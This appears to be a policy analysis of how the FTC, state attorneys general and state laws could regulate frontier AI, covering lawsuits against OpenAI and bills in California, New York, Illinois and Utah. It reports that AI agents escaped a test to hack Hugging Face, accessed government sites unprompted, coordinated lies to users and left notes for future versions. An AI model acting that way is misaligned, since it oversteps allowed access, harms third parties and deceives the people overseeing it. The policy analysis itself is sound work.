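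No link between the two inquiries is documented, and the FTC's earlier work on AI explains most of what they have in common. There could still be a link, since investigations are confidential and staff could have used what OpenAI told them in 2025 about its testing. Anthropic had given no such answers, because the FTC left it out of the chatbot study. At most, the chatbot inquiry probably saved the agency some time on one company.

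### Which dangers Section 5 covers

Deception is the easiest claim to bring against a developer that breaks its own safety promises. Suppose a company tells customers it never gives a model internet access without monitoring, but its incident records show that it often has. The FTC would only have to compare the marketing with the records, and its October demands cover both. The FTC's proposed policy statement on state AI laws also relies on companies' promises, according to Mint's *Everyone should be deeply suspicious*.

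But the promise has to matter to consumers. Frontier developers publish their most detailed safety commitments for governments and researchers, and a company could argue that few people choose a chatbot for its policy on bioweapons. The FTC would have a better case if the company had repeated the commitment in its advertising. Like private lawsuits, such enforcement gives companies a reason to put less in writing. Mandatory safety plans would counter that effect.

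A deception claim doesn't cover people who never heard the promise. Hugging Face was not relying on OpenAI's marketing when the agents broke in, so the FTC would have to argue unfairness. A useful precedent is *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), in which a federal appeals court upheld the agency's case against a company whose software let fraudsters create cheques on strangers' bank accounts. The victims were not customers and the fraudsters acted on their own, but the company had not properly checked who controlled the accounts. The case is closer to the misuse of an AI model than anything in the families' lawsuits.

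A claim over the Hugging Face breach would look fairly strong on this precedent. The injury has already happened, and Hugging Face could hardly have avoided an attack it didn't expect. The injury would be weighed against whatever OpenAI saved by not isolating its test properly, not against the benefit of AI as a whole. OpenAI could still argue that a company like Hugging Face is not a consumer, so the FTC would do better to point to harm to the site's users.

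The test is much harder to apply to a pathogen that nobody has yet made. The FTC can act against injuries that are "likely", but the chance of a catastrophe from any one model may be very small. The Commission faced this problem in a case against LabMD, a medical laboratory that had left patients' files exposed. It ruled in 2016 that a practice can be unfair if the possible injury is large, even when the chance of it is low. A federal appeals court paused the order later that year and doubted that "likely" could cover an injury with a low probability. Under the court's reading, a one-in-a-thousand chance of mass death would not count, even though preventing it would be worth a great deal.

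The court threw out the LabMD order in 2018 for a different reason. The order required a "reasonable" security programme without specifying what the company had to do, and the court held that this made it unenforceable. An order to keep a frontier model reasonably safe would have the same defect. The FTC would need to list particular measures, such as monitoring an agent's network traffic during tests, which would go out of date quickly. A company could agree to a vaguer standard in a settlement, but it might contest the wording if the FTC later sought penalties.

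The current Commission also seems unlikely to hold developers responsible for what their customers do. In 2024, before he became chairman, Ferguson dissented from a case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. He argued that possible misuse did not make the tool illegal. In December 2025, with Ferguson as chairman, the Commission set aside Rytr's consent order. He would find it easier to support a case about an AI agent that attacks someone during its developer's own test, because the developer is the user.

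### The chairman's view and the agency's resources

Five days before the FTC confirmed the investigation, Ferguson suggested that developers who instruct AI agents would be liable for the harm, according to The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*. He rejected the idea that agents "break loose" with desires of their own, and said that reviews of audit trails had shown the systems carrying out their instructions. He also suggested that the FTC's authority over companies that fail to disclose data breaches could extend to AI developers, which would let the agency punish late reports of incidents.

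His approach has the advantage of stopping a company from blaming its software, but it covers only part of what frontier-oversight advocates worry about. According to Keith, OpenAI described its models' contact with several government websites as unexpected. If an agent attacks a system it was not told to touch, the developer may still have acted unfairly by failing to contain it, and the FTC could find this without settling whether the agent had goals. A frontier regulator would need to know, because an agent that departs from its instructions in a small test could do so again when it is more capable. Investigators who assume agents do as they are told may not look for such departures.

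Ferguson says the country should use the legal tools it already has. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, made a related argument in an op-ed, which she discussed in *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI* (Aslam, Jarenwattananon and Summers, 2026). Ferguson goes further and distrusts the developers who ask for new rules. Walker reports that he accuses AI firms of trying to panic Americans into demanding a regulatory "moat" that would keep smaller competitors from catching up. Mint reports that he also thinks people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that support regulation while seeking exemptions from antitrust law.

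The suspicion is reasonable when a rule would apply to every company, because large firms can absorb the cost of compliance more easily. It is weaker for bills with a threshold of 10^26 operations, which exempt small developers. The request for antitrust exemptions deserves more caution, since an agreement among competitors to slow down could also protect their profits. Either way, the FTC's chairman treats enforcement of existing law as an alternative to frontier legislation, so opponents of such legislation could cite a successful case as a reason not to pass any.

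The agency is also short of people. Congress designed the Commission for five members, but Trump removed its two Democrats in March 2025, and the vote to begin a study of personalised pricing in October 2026 was 2–0. The FTC's budget for the 2024 fiscal year was about $426 million, for both antitrust and consumer protection. Besides investigating AI developers, it is studying how airlines and delivery apps set prices and seeking comment on a rule against online advertising fraud. Two 50-page demands could bring in a huge number of documents, and interpreting a developer's test results takes specialists whom a consumer-protection agency has had little reason to hire.

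METR could supply some of that expertise, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both used it to analyse incidents involving their agents. Section 5 mostly applies to for-profit businesses, so METR is more likely to be a witness than a defendant. But if helping a developer investigate an incident brings a federal demand for documents, other outside evaluators may hesitate to take on the work, and developers may hesitate to let them in.

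## State attorneys general: from warning letters to lawsuits over autonomous agents

State attorneys general enforce consumer-protection laws much like the FTC's, but unlike the FTC they can usually seek penalties for a first violation. In August 2025 they wrote to AI companies about chatbots that flirted with children. By October 2026 one state wanted a judge to halt OpenAI's tests of advanced models, and another wanted to stop the company from developing any new model without outside approval. This is the closest a child-safety campaign has come to restricting frontier AI development. The evidence so far is letters, subpoenas and court filings, which show what the states want more clearly than what a judge will grant.

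### From flirting chatbots to a hacked company

On August 25, 2025, 44 attorneys general from both parties wrote to 13 companies about Meta's leaked chatbot guidelines and similar reports. The recipients included OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic and the makers of companion apps. The National Association of Attorneys General, which sent the letter for the group, noted that the letter proposed no specific enforcement. But the signatories admitted that government had acted too slowly on social media and promised not to repeat the mistake.

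The Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (2025) quotes Jonathan Skrmetti, one of the letter's four sponsors, on why the Meta documents were so bad. "It's one thing for an algorithm to go astray," he said, because that can be fixed, and another for executives to approve the behaviour. A year later, some of his colleagues were threatening OpenAI over the first kind of failure.

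Attorneys general sent a second bipartisan letter on December 10, 2025. According to Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025), it asked OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others for more quality control over chatbots. It mainly concerned sycophantic and delusional output, which flatters users or feeds their false beliefs, so it covered vulnerable adults as well as children. The attorneys general wanted companies to test models for this before release, let outside auditors publish their findings without the company's approval, and report incidents much as they would report a data breach. Advocates of frontier oversight also want testing, audits and incident reports. The letter came seven months before the Hugging Face breach, so it is good evidence that concern for chatbot users was already pushing officials towards auditing models.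 However, these audits would not have checked whether models help with cyberattacks or pathogens.

By mid-2026, states were investigating OpenAI over its engagement algorithms, handling of health data, sycophancy, and marketing to minors and older people, according to CNN's *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Tech Jacks Solutions cites a Wall Street Journal report that 42 attorneys general had joined a single investigation by June, but adds that no official source had confirmed it.

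After the breach, 15 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on August 3, 2026, in a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026). They asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of documents, including records of earlier break-ins by its models, staff complaints about safeguards, and notes that agents had apparently left for future versions of themselves. They also demanded that OpenAI not punish whistleblowers, and asked it to stop testing its models on advanced hacking until it could show that it had the tests under control. Incident records, safety procedures and whistleblower protection are standard parts of frontier bills, and the attorneys general asked for them without any frontier law. However, a request to preserve documents only stops a company from destroying them. Alabama went further on August 21, when it issued a subpoena to find out whether OpenAI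 had broken the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act (Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026)).

The August 2026 letter does not mention children. Signatories of the 2025 letter are not over-represented among the states that later pursued rogue agents, as we would expect if the children's campaign had recruited those states. Forty-two of the 50 states (84%) signed the 2025 letter; the other two signatures came from territories. Of the 15 states behind the hacking letter, 11 (73%) had signed the 2025 letter, as had six of the eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026. Alabama had not signed the 2025 letter.

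The hacking letter is a better guide to who sued than the children's letter. Only 15 states signed the hacking letter, but they include six of the eight October plaintiffs. Party explains part of this overlap. All 15 signatories were Republicans, as State AG Report's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Calling for OpenAI Transparency* points out, and so were seven of the eight plaintiffs. The numbers are small, and nearly every state signed the children's letter, so signing it reveals little about which states would sue. Still, the comparison doesn't support the idea that the children's letter determined who would act on agents.

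Iowa's paperwork gives the vehicle theory more support. On April 29, 2026, more than two months before the breach, the attorney general's office asked for permission to hire a private law firm, Kibler Fowler & Cave, to investigate OpenAI and possibly sue it. Iowa Attorney General's *Retention of Special Counsel* (2026) explains that the claims would be new to the courts and would need extensive resources. The firm would work for a contingent fee, a share of whatever the state won. Iowa was therefore already preparing a case against OpenAI when the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, and its attorney general, Brenna Bird, led the August letter. The April request mentions neither children nor agents. It covers products "including but not limited to ChatGPT" and says that some difficult antitrust questions are expected. The request is evidence that Iowa had a consumer-protection case under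 way that it could extend to agents, but not that it had a child-safety case.

### Florida's case before and after the breach

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names Altman and five OpenAI entities as defendants. It draws on Adam Raine's death and on the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which two people died. Prosecutors had reviewed the accused gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. The shooting victims were not OpenAI's users, so the court may have to decide whether a developer is liable for a user's violence against others.

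OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT* lists the ten counts. Three are for unfair, unconscionable and deceptive practices under Florida's consumer-protection law. A fourth is based on the federal children's privacy law, on the theory that breaking it is an unfair practice under state law. This approach probably helps Florida stay out of federal court. The others include negligence, fraud and two counts of strict product liability, which treat ChatGPT as a defective product. Judge Conway had accepted a similar product-liability theory under Florida law in Megan Garcia's case a year earlier, and the state was very likely building on that ruling.

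In June, Florida wanted penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, damages, the return of profits and an injunction, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. On September 28, after the breach and after Altman had publicly called for limits on the technology, Attorney General James Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply until trial. WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* lists the orders he wanted:

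- OpenAI would stop developing new models without independent safety guardrails and approval.
- It would stop offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, and stop collecting data from children under 13 without a parent's verified consent.
- It would stop marketing ChatGPT as safe, and would warn users of the risks at every login.
- ChatGPT would stop claiming human feelings, and would stop using the first person.
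- It would stop prolonging conversations to keep users engaged.

The first request is the most ambitious in any of these cases because it would require a developer to get outside approval before building a model. That amounts to licensing, which California, New York and Illinois did not attempt in their frontier laws. Uthmeier presented the request as a favour to the defendants. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," his lawyers wrote, as quoted in WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026).

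Florida is the best example of a case about users that grew into a case about frontier development. The same official, court and statute were involved before and after July 2026. But Uthmeier's request for an injunction, which is what matters for frontier oversight, relies on the consumer-protection law rather than the product-liability theory that came from Garcia's suit. That law expressly allows injunctions, so he says the state has to show only that it will probably win, without also proving irreparable harm.

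The remedy Florida seeks is a poor fit for the alleged wrong. If OpenAI lied to parents about safety, a court would naturally order it to stop lying. To justify a ban on developing models, Florida would have to show that development itself is an unfair practice, but the injury it can prove is to people who used an existing product. The motion also looks careless because it asks a judge to regulate a chatbot's use of the first person, which would invite a First Amendment challenge.

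### What the eight states alleged in October

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states shared the same counsel and that large parts of the complaints are identical. Kansas Attorney General Kris Kobach said it would be "foolish" to wait for Congress, where members had introduced more than 150 bills but committees had not voted on the vast majority (HPPR's *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts* (2026)).

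**Children.** The states say that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as suitable for teenagers, designed it to imitate human compassion, and collected children's data without proper consent. Iowa drew some of its evidence from parents' lawsuits, which its petition cites. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* reports that some states want the company to delete data it collected unlawfully from minors. OpenAI answers that users under 18 need a parent's permission, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information or similar purposes. Its better defence may be that the complaints describe an old version of the product. In August it released a version for teenagers with stronger protections, though Common Sense Media found in October that some of them didn't work as intended, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*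 (2026).

The main charge in all eight suits is **false promises of safety**, and it isn't limited to children. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the evidence includes the age rating OpenAI gave its app, its largely abandoned nonprofit status, and its broken pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. OpenAI made that pledge in 2023 for research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. So the states are already using a broken promise about catastrophic risk as evidence of deception, in a complaint addressed mainly to parents.

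State law can make such a claim easier to prove than it would be for the FTC. Iowa's Consumer Fraud Act, for example, applies to a deceptive practice whether or not it misled anyone. But the state still has to connect a promise about research with the sale of a product.

Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* quotes Kansas's account of models that accessed the internet without permission, hacked other companies, coordinated lies to their users and wrote themselves new instructions. Idaho refers to "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". The states argue that OpenAI could have foreseen the risk from rogue agents, as it could the risk to teenagers. OpenAI says it is reviewing its misaligned models and has found nothing close to the July incident.

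Most of the states seem to cite the agents as one more example of unsafe conduct by a company that presents itself as safe. Iowa's complaint, however, has a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. That count is stronger evidence for the vehicle theory than anything in the other complaints, because it could succeed even if a jury rejected every claim about children.

### Whether consumer law can reach a test

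Iowa's testing count is open to the objection that the agents escaped from an internal test, one of the models was not on sale, and the injured company was not an Iowa consumer. If the count depends on Iowa's Consumer Fraud Act, which covers unfair practices connected with the sale, lease or advertisement of goods or services, the state needs to connect the test to something OpenAI sold. It could argue that testing is part of making a commercial product, as crash tests are for a carmaker. The July test included GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, which would help. If the count depends on negligence instead, Iowa would have to explain what harm it suffered. Florida's consumer law would suit a claim about testing better because it covers conduct in any trade or commerce.

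Penalties are also a poor fit, because consumer statutes usually base them on the number of violations rather than the amount of damage. Arkansas is seeking $10,000 per violation, according to Stan (2026), *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*. If OpenAI misled 100,000 people in Arkansas and a court counted each of them as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $1 billion. The Hugging Face breach might count as a single violation, with a maximum of $10,000. Even if a court counted all of the roughly 17,000 hostile actions that Hugging Face recorded, the total would be $170 million, and Arkansas would have to convince a judge that it should collect the money.

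An injunction would therefore matter more than money, and Arkansas is seeking one. Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children* reports that the state asked for a halt to "testing of advanced AI models until adequate safeguards are implemented". This could easily make things worse, because developers test models for hacking ability to find out how dangerous they are before release, and frontier-oversight advocates want more of those tests. If an order stopped the tests but not training or release, models would have the same abilities but less would be known about them. The August letter had the same problem, although it would have let OpenAI resume once it showed that it could test safely. A better order would require isolated networks, live monitoring and prompt reports of any escape. Florida's request at least covers the decision to build a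 model, but it does not define "approval" or specify who would give it.

State lawyers have experience with orders of the better kind from data-breach cases. In October 2026 Connecticut settled with Frontier Communications, a telephone company unconnected with frontier AI, after an intruder stole personal data on 58,841 residents. Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026) reports that the company paid $625,000 and must set up a security programme, an incident response plan and an outside assessment within a year. A settlement with OpenAI could include most of these terms. But the Connecticut case involved residents whose data was stolen, and the suits over rogue agents don't yet have comparable victims.

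### What California and Delaware got from OpenAI's restructuring

The attorneys general of California and Delaware did not join the October suits, but a year earlier they had used charity law to obtain terms on frontier safety from OpenAI. OpenAI, which is incorporated in Delaware and based in California, began as a nonprofit. State attorneys general supervise charitable assets, so the company could not easily move its business into a more conventional for-profit structure over their objections. Community groups had pressed California to intervene, arguing in a petition published by the San Francisco Foundation that defending OpenAI's charitable assets would also advance public safety and the state's policy on threats from AI.

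On September 5, 2025, ten days after Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, Attorneys General Rob Bonta of California and Kathy Jennings of Delaware wrote to the company about the suicide of a young Californian and a murder-suicide in Connecticut, both of which followed long conversations with its chatbot. They said OpenAI's safeguards had not worked.

On October 28 the attorneys general let OpenAI's restructuring go ahead on conditions. The nonprofit kept control of the new company, including the power to appoint its directors. On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's safety committee can require the company to take precautions, up to halting the release of a model. OpenAI also has to give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

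These are probably the strongest frontier-safety terms that any attorney general has obtained, and they apply to all of OpenAI's models, whoever uses them. But the deaths don't explain much of them, because both offices had been examining the restructuring for months before the Raine family sued, and the safety committee dated from 2024. The deaths may have made it harder for OpenAI to resist and for the officials to accept vague promises, but the attorneys general's power came from OpenAI's history as a charity. Google, Meta and Anthropic don't have that history, so no state could use the same method on them.

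The terms did not prevent the Hugging Face breach either. A committee that can halt a release has less influence over tests of unreleased models. The October plaintiffs also cite OpenAI's largely abandoned nonprofit status as evidence of a false front, which reflects awkwardly on a structure that two of their colleagues had approved.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

On the day of the eight lawsuits, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in Character.AI's bankruptcy. According to National Law Review, they wanted any buyer of the business to deal with the risks from its features, the number of minors who use it, and the sensitive conversations it holds. In early December, states were seeking to delay the sale hearing, Geoghegan reported.

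Forty states joined this filing, compared with eight that sued OpenAI. One reason is cost, since a notice reserves a state's rights without committing it to a trial. Another is that nearly every attorney general agrees about children's chat logs. The notice doesn't deal with frontier risk, so here child-safety enforcement stayed within its original subject.

Safety promises and consent orders bind the company that agreed to them, but they might not bind whoever buys its assets in bankruptcy, where the court tries to get the highest price. Character.AI's most sensitive asset is its users' conversations, while a failed frontier developer's would be its model weights. States have attached conditions to data in such cases. California's October settlement with the former 23andMe, a genetic-testing company that went bankrupt, preserved customers' right to have their genetic data deleted regardless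 of who owns the company. A state would find it much harder to claim a say over model weights, because no customer has a personal right to them.

### What the states could win, and from whom

States hope to repeat their success against Meta. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial over social media addiction and resolved claims by nearly every state. Because the cases concerned children, Meta also agreed to stronger protections for them on Facebook and Instagram. States can therefore force one of the world's richest companies to pay and to change its products.

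OpenAI's settlement could follow the same pattern and leave out autonomous agents. The company has already built a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, so it could agree to improve it at modest cost. Iowa's private lawyers also have a reason to leave agents out, because the state planned to pay their firm from the proceeds. Penalties for misleading users could bring in a great deal of money, while an order about how OpenAI isolates its tests would bring in none. The attorneys general can overrule their lawyers, but they also want a result that parents will understand.

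In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and said it would resume only with additional safeguards. It might be willing to sign an order that repeats what it has already announced, and the states could then ask a judge to punish any breach. Making this voluntary pause enforceable would do more for frontier oversight than most of what the states have asked for.

Nine state courts, including Florida's, are due to consider many of the same claims at once, and their judges may well disagree. Oregon added another case in November, suing OpenAI over child safety (Campbell 2026, *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety*). The court in Polk County, where Iowa sued, has already let the state's consumer-fraud suit against the game platform Roblox proceed (Iowa Attorney General's *Newsroom*). That is a good sign for the claims about children but has little bearing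 on those about testing.

Disagreement would affect the two kinds of claim differently. OpenAI could block minors in Florida and serve them in Georgia, but it cannot train a model safely for Iowa alone, so a single order on training or testing would in practice protect the whole country. A county judge, however, will hesitate to control research in California on behalf of 49 other states, and OpenAI would object that the state was regulating conduct beyond its borders. In 2023 the Supreme Court refused to strike down a California pork law just because it affected farmers elsewhere, but that law applied to meat sold in California, a more modest claim than Florida's. Congress could also interfere by passing the FRONTIER Act, under which a state might have to show that its order was not the kind of audit or reporting duty that the bill reserves to the federal government.

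Each suit also binds only one company. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their own systems took unsanctioned actions during cybersecurity tests, but the October plaintiffs sued only OpenAI. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri as saying the company wanted policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". Meta made a similar appeal after its settlement. Both appeals are plainly self-interested, but a defendant that wants its rivals under the same rules is a useful ally for anyone trying to pass a general law.

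Finally, the plaintiffs could change. Six of the eight states were due to elect an attorney general on November 3, less than three weeks after they sued, and a successor can narrow a case, settle it cheaply or drop it. The current officials also disagree about what they want. JB McCuskey of West Virginia said the suits should not impede AI, which he expects to cure cancer, while Arkansas was asking a judge to stop OpenAI's tests. Kris Mayes of Arizona, the only Democrat among the eight, spoke mainly about children when she announced her suit. The claims about children are most likely to survive a change of attorney general, because both parties already support them.

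## State laws for minors beside state laws for frontier developers

Iowa and Florida had to stretch general consumer-protection statutes to cover OpenAI's tests and training, because neither had a law written for frontier developers. By then three states had such laws: California, New York and then Illinois, whose governor signed its law in July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Other states have passed laws only on chatbots.

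Both kinds of law require a company to publish a safety protocol and report to a state office. But the companies report different information to different offices, so a state that regulates chatbots will learn little from it about overseeing frontier developers. Utah's HB 286, which would have combined the two kinds of law, failed.

### What the enacted laws require

Governor Newsom signed California's frontier law, SB 53, on September 29, 2025, and its chatbot law, SB 243, two weeks later. SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), applies to anyone who offers Californians a chatbot that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship, regardless of company size. The frontier laws put their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The table compares SB 243 with SB 53, which Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) summarises,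 and with the texts of the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| Law | Who must comply | What triggers a duty | What the company must do or report | Who enforces | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243 (California) | Operators of companion chatbots, of any size | Offering the chatbot; a user expressing suicidal thoughts; knowing that a user is a minor | Publish a protocol on suicide and self-harm; refer users to crisis services; remind minors every three hours that the chatbot is not human; from July 2027, report yearly to the Office of Suicide Prevention | Injured people, by suing | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees |
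| SB 53 (California) | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Crossing the threshold; releasing a model; a critical safety incident | Publish a safety framework; send risk assessments and, within 15 days, incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services; protect whistleblowers | Attorney general | Up to $1 million |
| RAISE Act (New York) | As in SB 53, if the model operates in New York | As in SB 53 | Publish a framework; report incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the Department of Financial Services; file a statement of ownership and pay a share of the office's costs | Attorney general; the office for missing filings | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
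| SB 315 (Illinois) | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | Publish a framework; report incidents within 72 hours to the emergency management agency and the attorney general; hire an independent auditor every year | Attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

Only the two California laws were in force by December 2026. New York's and Illinois's take effect on January 1, 2027, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois law won't require developers to have a framework or an audit until 2028.

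The 2026 chatbot laws mostly follow SB 243. Washington's HB 2225 requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI and bars them from producing sexually explicit or otherwise harmful content for minors, according to PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026). Its sponsor, Lisa Callan, said that a national law would be better "but we can't wait".

The sharpest difference in the table is who can sue. Child-safety advocates won a private right of action in California, while MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that none of the three frontier laws has one. This can make the children's law more expensive to break. If 10,000 users could each show that a missing crisis protocol had injured them, the operator would owe at least $10 million, ten times the maximum for a first violation of a frontier law. Ten thousand is a high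 estimate, since each user would have to prove an injury. But the frontier penalties are still small for companies that must earn $500 million a year to face the main duties. New York's legislature originally wanted penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, but accepted a tenth of those amounts in the final version.

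### What carries over from one kind of law to the other

The requirement to publish a protocol carries over most easily between the two kinds of law. Both require companies to publish their safety procedures, which lawyers can then compare with what the companies did. SB 243 specifies part of the protocol by requiring chatbots to refer suicidal users to a crisis line. The frontier laws let developers decide what their frameworks contain, but require them to follow those frameworks and forbid them to mislead the public about doing so. New York can penalise a large developer simply for failing to follow its plan.

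Experience with incident reports under the laws for minors carries over to frontier developers less well than the shared vocabulary suggests. SB 243 makes operators count how often they referred users to crisis services, so it records the cases where the safeguard worked. Suppose 1,000 users tell each of two chatbots that they are thinking of suicide. If one chatbot detects 900 of them and the other detects 300, their operators report 900 and 300 referrals, and the worse product appears to have fewer users in trouble. The law requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but its list of what operators may report omits both the total number of users who express suicidal thoughts and the number of deaths. An office that reads these filings will get little practice in finding out why a system failed.

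The frontier laws do require developers to report failures, but they define failures narrowly. In New York and Illinois, a developer that loses control of a model must report it only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if its agents' conduct counted as deception of that kind. OpenAI could reasonably have argued that it didn't.

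Of these laws, only Illinois's frontier law requires outside audits. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must show the auditor unredacted documents and publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days. However, the auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law and its own framework, not whether the model is dangerous. Much of that work is ordinary compliance auditing, and a firm that can do it could probably also check whether a chatbot company follows its crisis protocol. If children's laws adopted such audits, the practice would spread from frontier law to children's law, the reverse of what the vehicle theory predicts.

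The last possibility is that an office's staff learn to read technical filings, and the two kinds of law differ most on this point. California sends chatbot reports to suicide-prevention staff in its public health department and frontier reports to emergency planners. For frontier reports, New York chose a financial regulator and Illinois an emergency agency. New York's office may well become the most capable because large developers will pay for it, but its staff won't learn anything from children's cases.

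Other parts of the children's laws do not help prevent a catastrophe. Crisis referrals and reminders that the chatbot is a machine are meant to protect vulnerable users, but someone who wants help with a pathogen already knows it is a machine. Age checks don't help either, and SB 243 doesn't require them. Its duties to minors apply only when the operator knows that the user is a minor.

### How Utah's HB 286 joined the two

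The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), the committee version of HB 286, put risks to children and catastrophic risks under one set of procedures. Doug Fiefia, a former Google sales manager, wrote that bill and another in 2026 that dealt only with companion chatbots. He told Deseret News (2026) that both came "from the same place", AI's effect on children's lives.

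HB 286's main duties would have applied to developers above the usual threshold of 10^26 operations that had revenue of at least $500 million in the previous year. These companies would have had to publish a public safety plan for catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A company that also ran a chatbot with a million monthly users that minors were likely to use would have had to publish a child protection plan as well. Both plans would have had to describe how the company assessed risks, reduced them and used outside evaluators.

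Parts of the bill would have covered both child safety and frontier models. Companies would have had 15 days to report either a chatbot that drove a child to self-harm or a model that escaped its developer's control, in both cases to the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Whistleblowers would have had the same protection on either subject. Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones would have gone into an account that legislators could use to pay for investigations and for experts in "artificial intelligence safety and frontier models". A fine over a teenager's death could therefore have helped pay for specialists in loss of control. No enacted law in the table links the two subjects in this way, although the bill itself appropriated no money.

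HB 286 also defined a critical safety incident more broadly than New York and Illinois do. A loss of control counted if it showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, even if nobody was hurt. The Hugging Face breach would have met that definition much more easily.

The bill's child-safety half was weaker. The child protection plan applied only to large frontier developers, so the requirement would have covered ChatGPT but almost certainly not Character.AI. Parents had no right to sue under the bill. A company had to alert the police or another public safety agency within 24 hours when a catastrophic-type incident put lives at immediate risk, but not when a chatbot put a single child at risk. Despite how he presented the bill, Fiefia had started from the standard frontier bill and added child-safety provisions to it.

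### The White House letter and the bill's failure

Fiefia told the story of Adam Raine when presenting the bill to a House committee on January 27, 2026, according to *Utah bill requires AI companies to share safety plans* (Cabrera, 2026). The committee approved it 8–0. On February 5 the House "circled" the bill, postponing it on the floor. A week later, the White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), a one-sentence memo, called the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda.

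The memo therefore can't have caused the first delay, but the White House may have caused it. Axios' *White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill* (2026) cites a source who said White House officials had spent the previous two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill and had not suggested any changes that would make it acceptable to them. The memo went to the Senate majority leader, Kirk Cullimore, while the bill was still in the House.

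The bill never left the House. PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), which tracks the bill's history, shows that it went back to the Rules Committee on March 3 and into the file of dead bills on March 6, without a floor vote. Some accounts, including Broadband Breakfast's, wrongly say it died in the Senate. Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, told Axios that the memo had "created enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it" (*White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny*, 2026).

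### Whether the children's provisions helped

They helped gather support. Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public* reports Fiefia's claim that 90% of Utah voters backed the bill and that child-safety groups had helped shape it. *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* (Cabrera, 2026) reports that bereaved parents from the group ParentsRISE! wrote to the governor and legislative leaders to plead for it. A parents' group was lobbying for a bill that was mostly about catastrophic risk, as the vehicle theory predicts, though the parents based their case on what had happened to families.

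The bill's child-safety half also gave Republicans a way to criticise their own president that a bill about pathogens alone would not have. Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) reports that more than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states asked the president on March 3 to ease the pressure, citing his executive order's exemption for child-safety laws. The Institute for Family Studies' *The White House is wrong* (2026) accused the administration of going back on its word.

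None of this changed the House leadership's position. Speaker Mike Schultz told reporters that he understood the administration's concern about states legislating on national security. He said he would keep studying HB 286 and that the House would "for sure" go ahead with Fiefia's chatbot bill, HB 438, which it passed 68 to 1. Fiefia had announced HB 438 before the White House intervened, so it wasn't created to replace HB 286, but it made HB 286 easier to abandon because legislators who wanted to protect children had another bill to vote for.

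HB 438 then failed too. The Senate voted 12 to 15 on March 5, leaving the bill three votes short of a majority of the chamber, according to Better Utah Institute's tracker. The White House probably did not cause the defeat, since Governor Spencer Cox said in PBS Utah's *What's Next for Bills That Didn't Pass the Legislature* (2026) that it wanted states to do everything they could to protect children. Dealing only with child safety was therefore not enough to get the bill passed.

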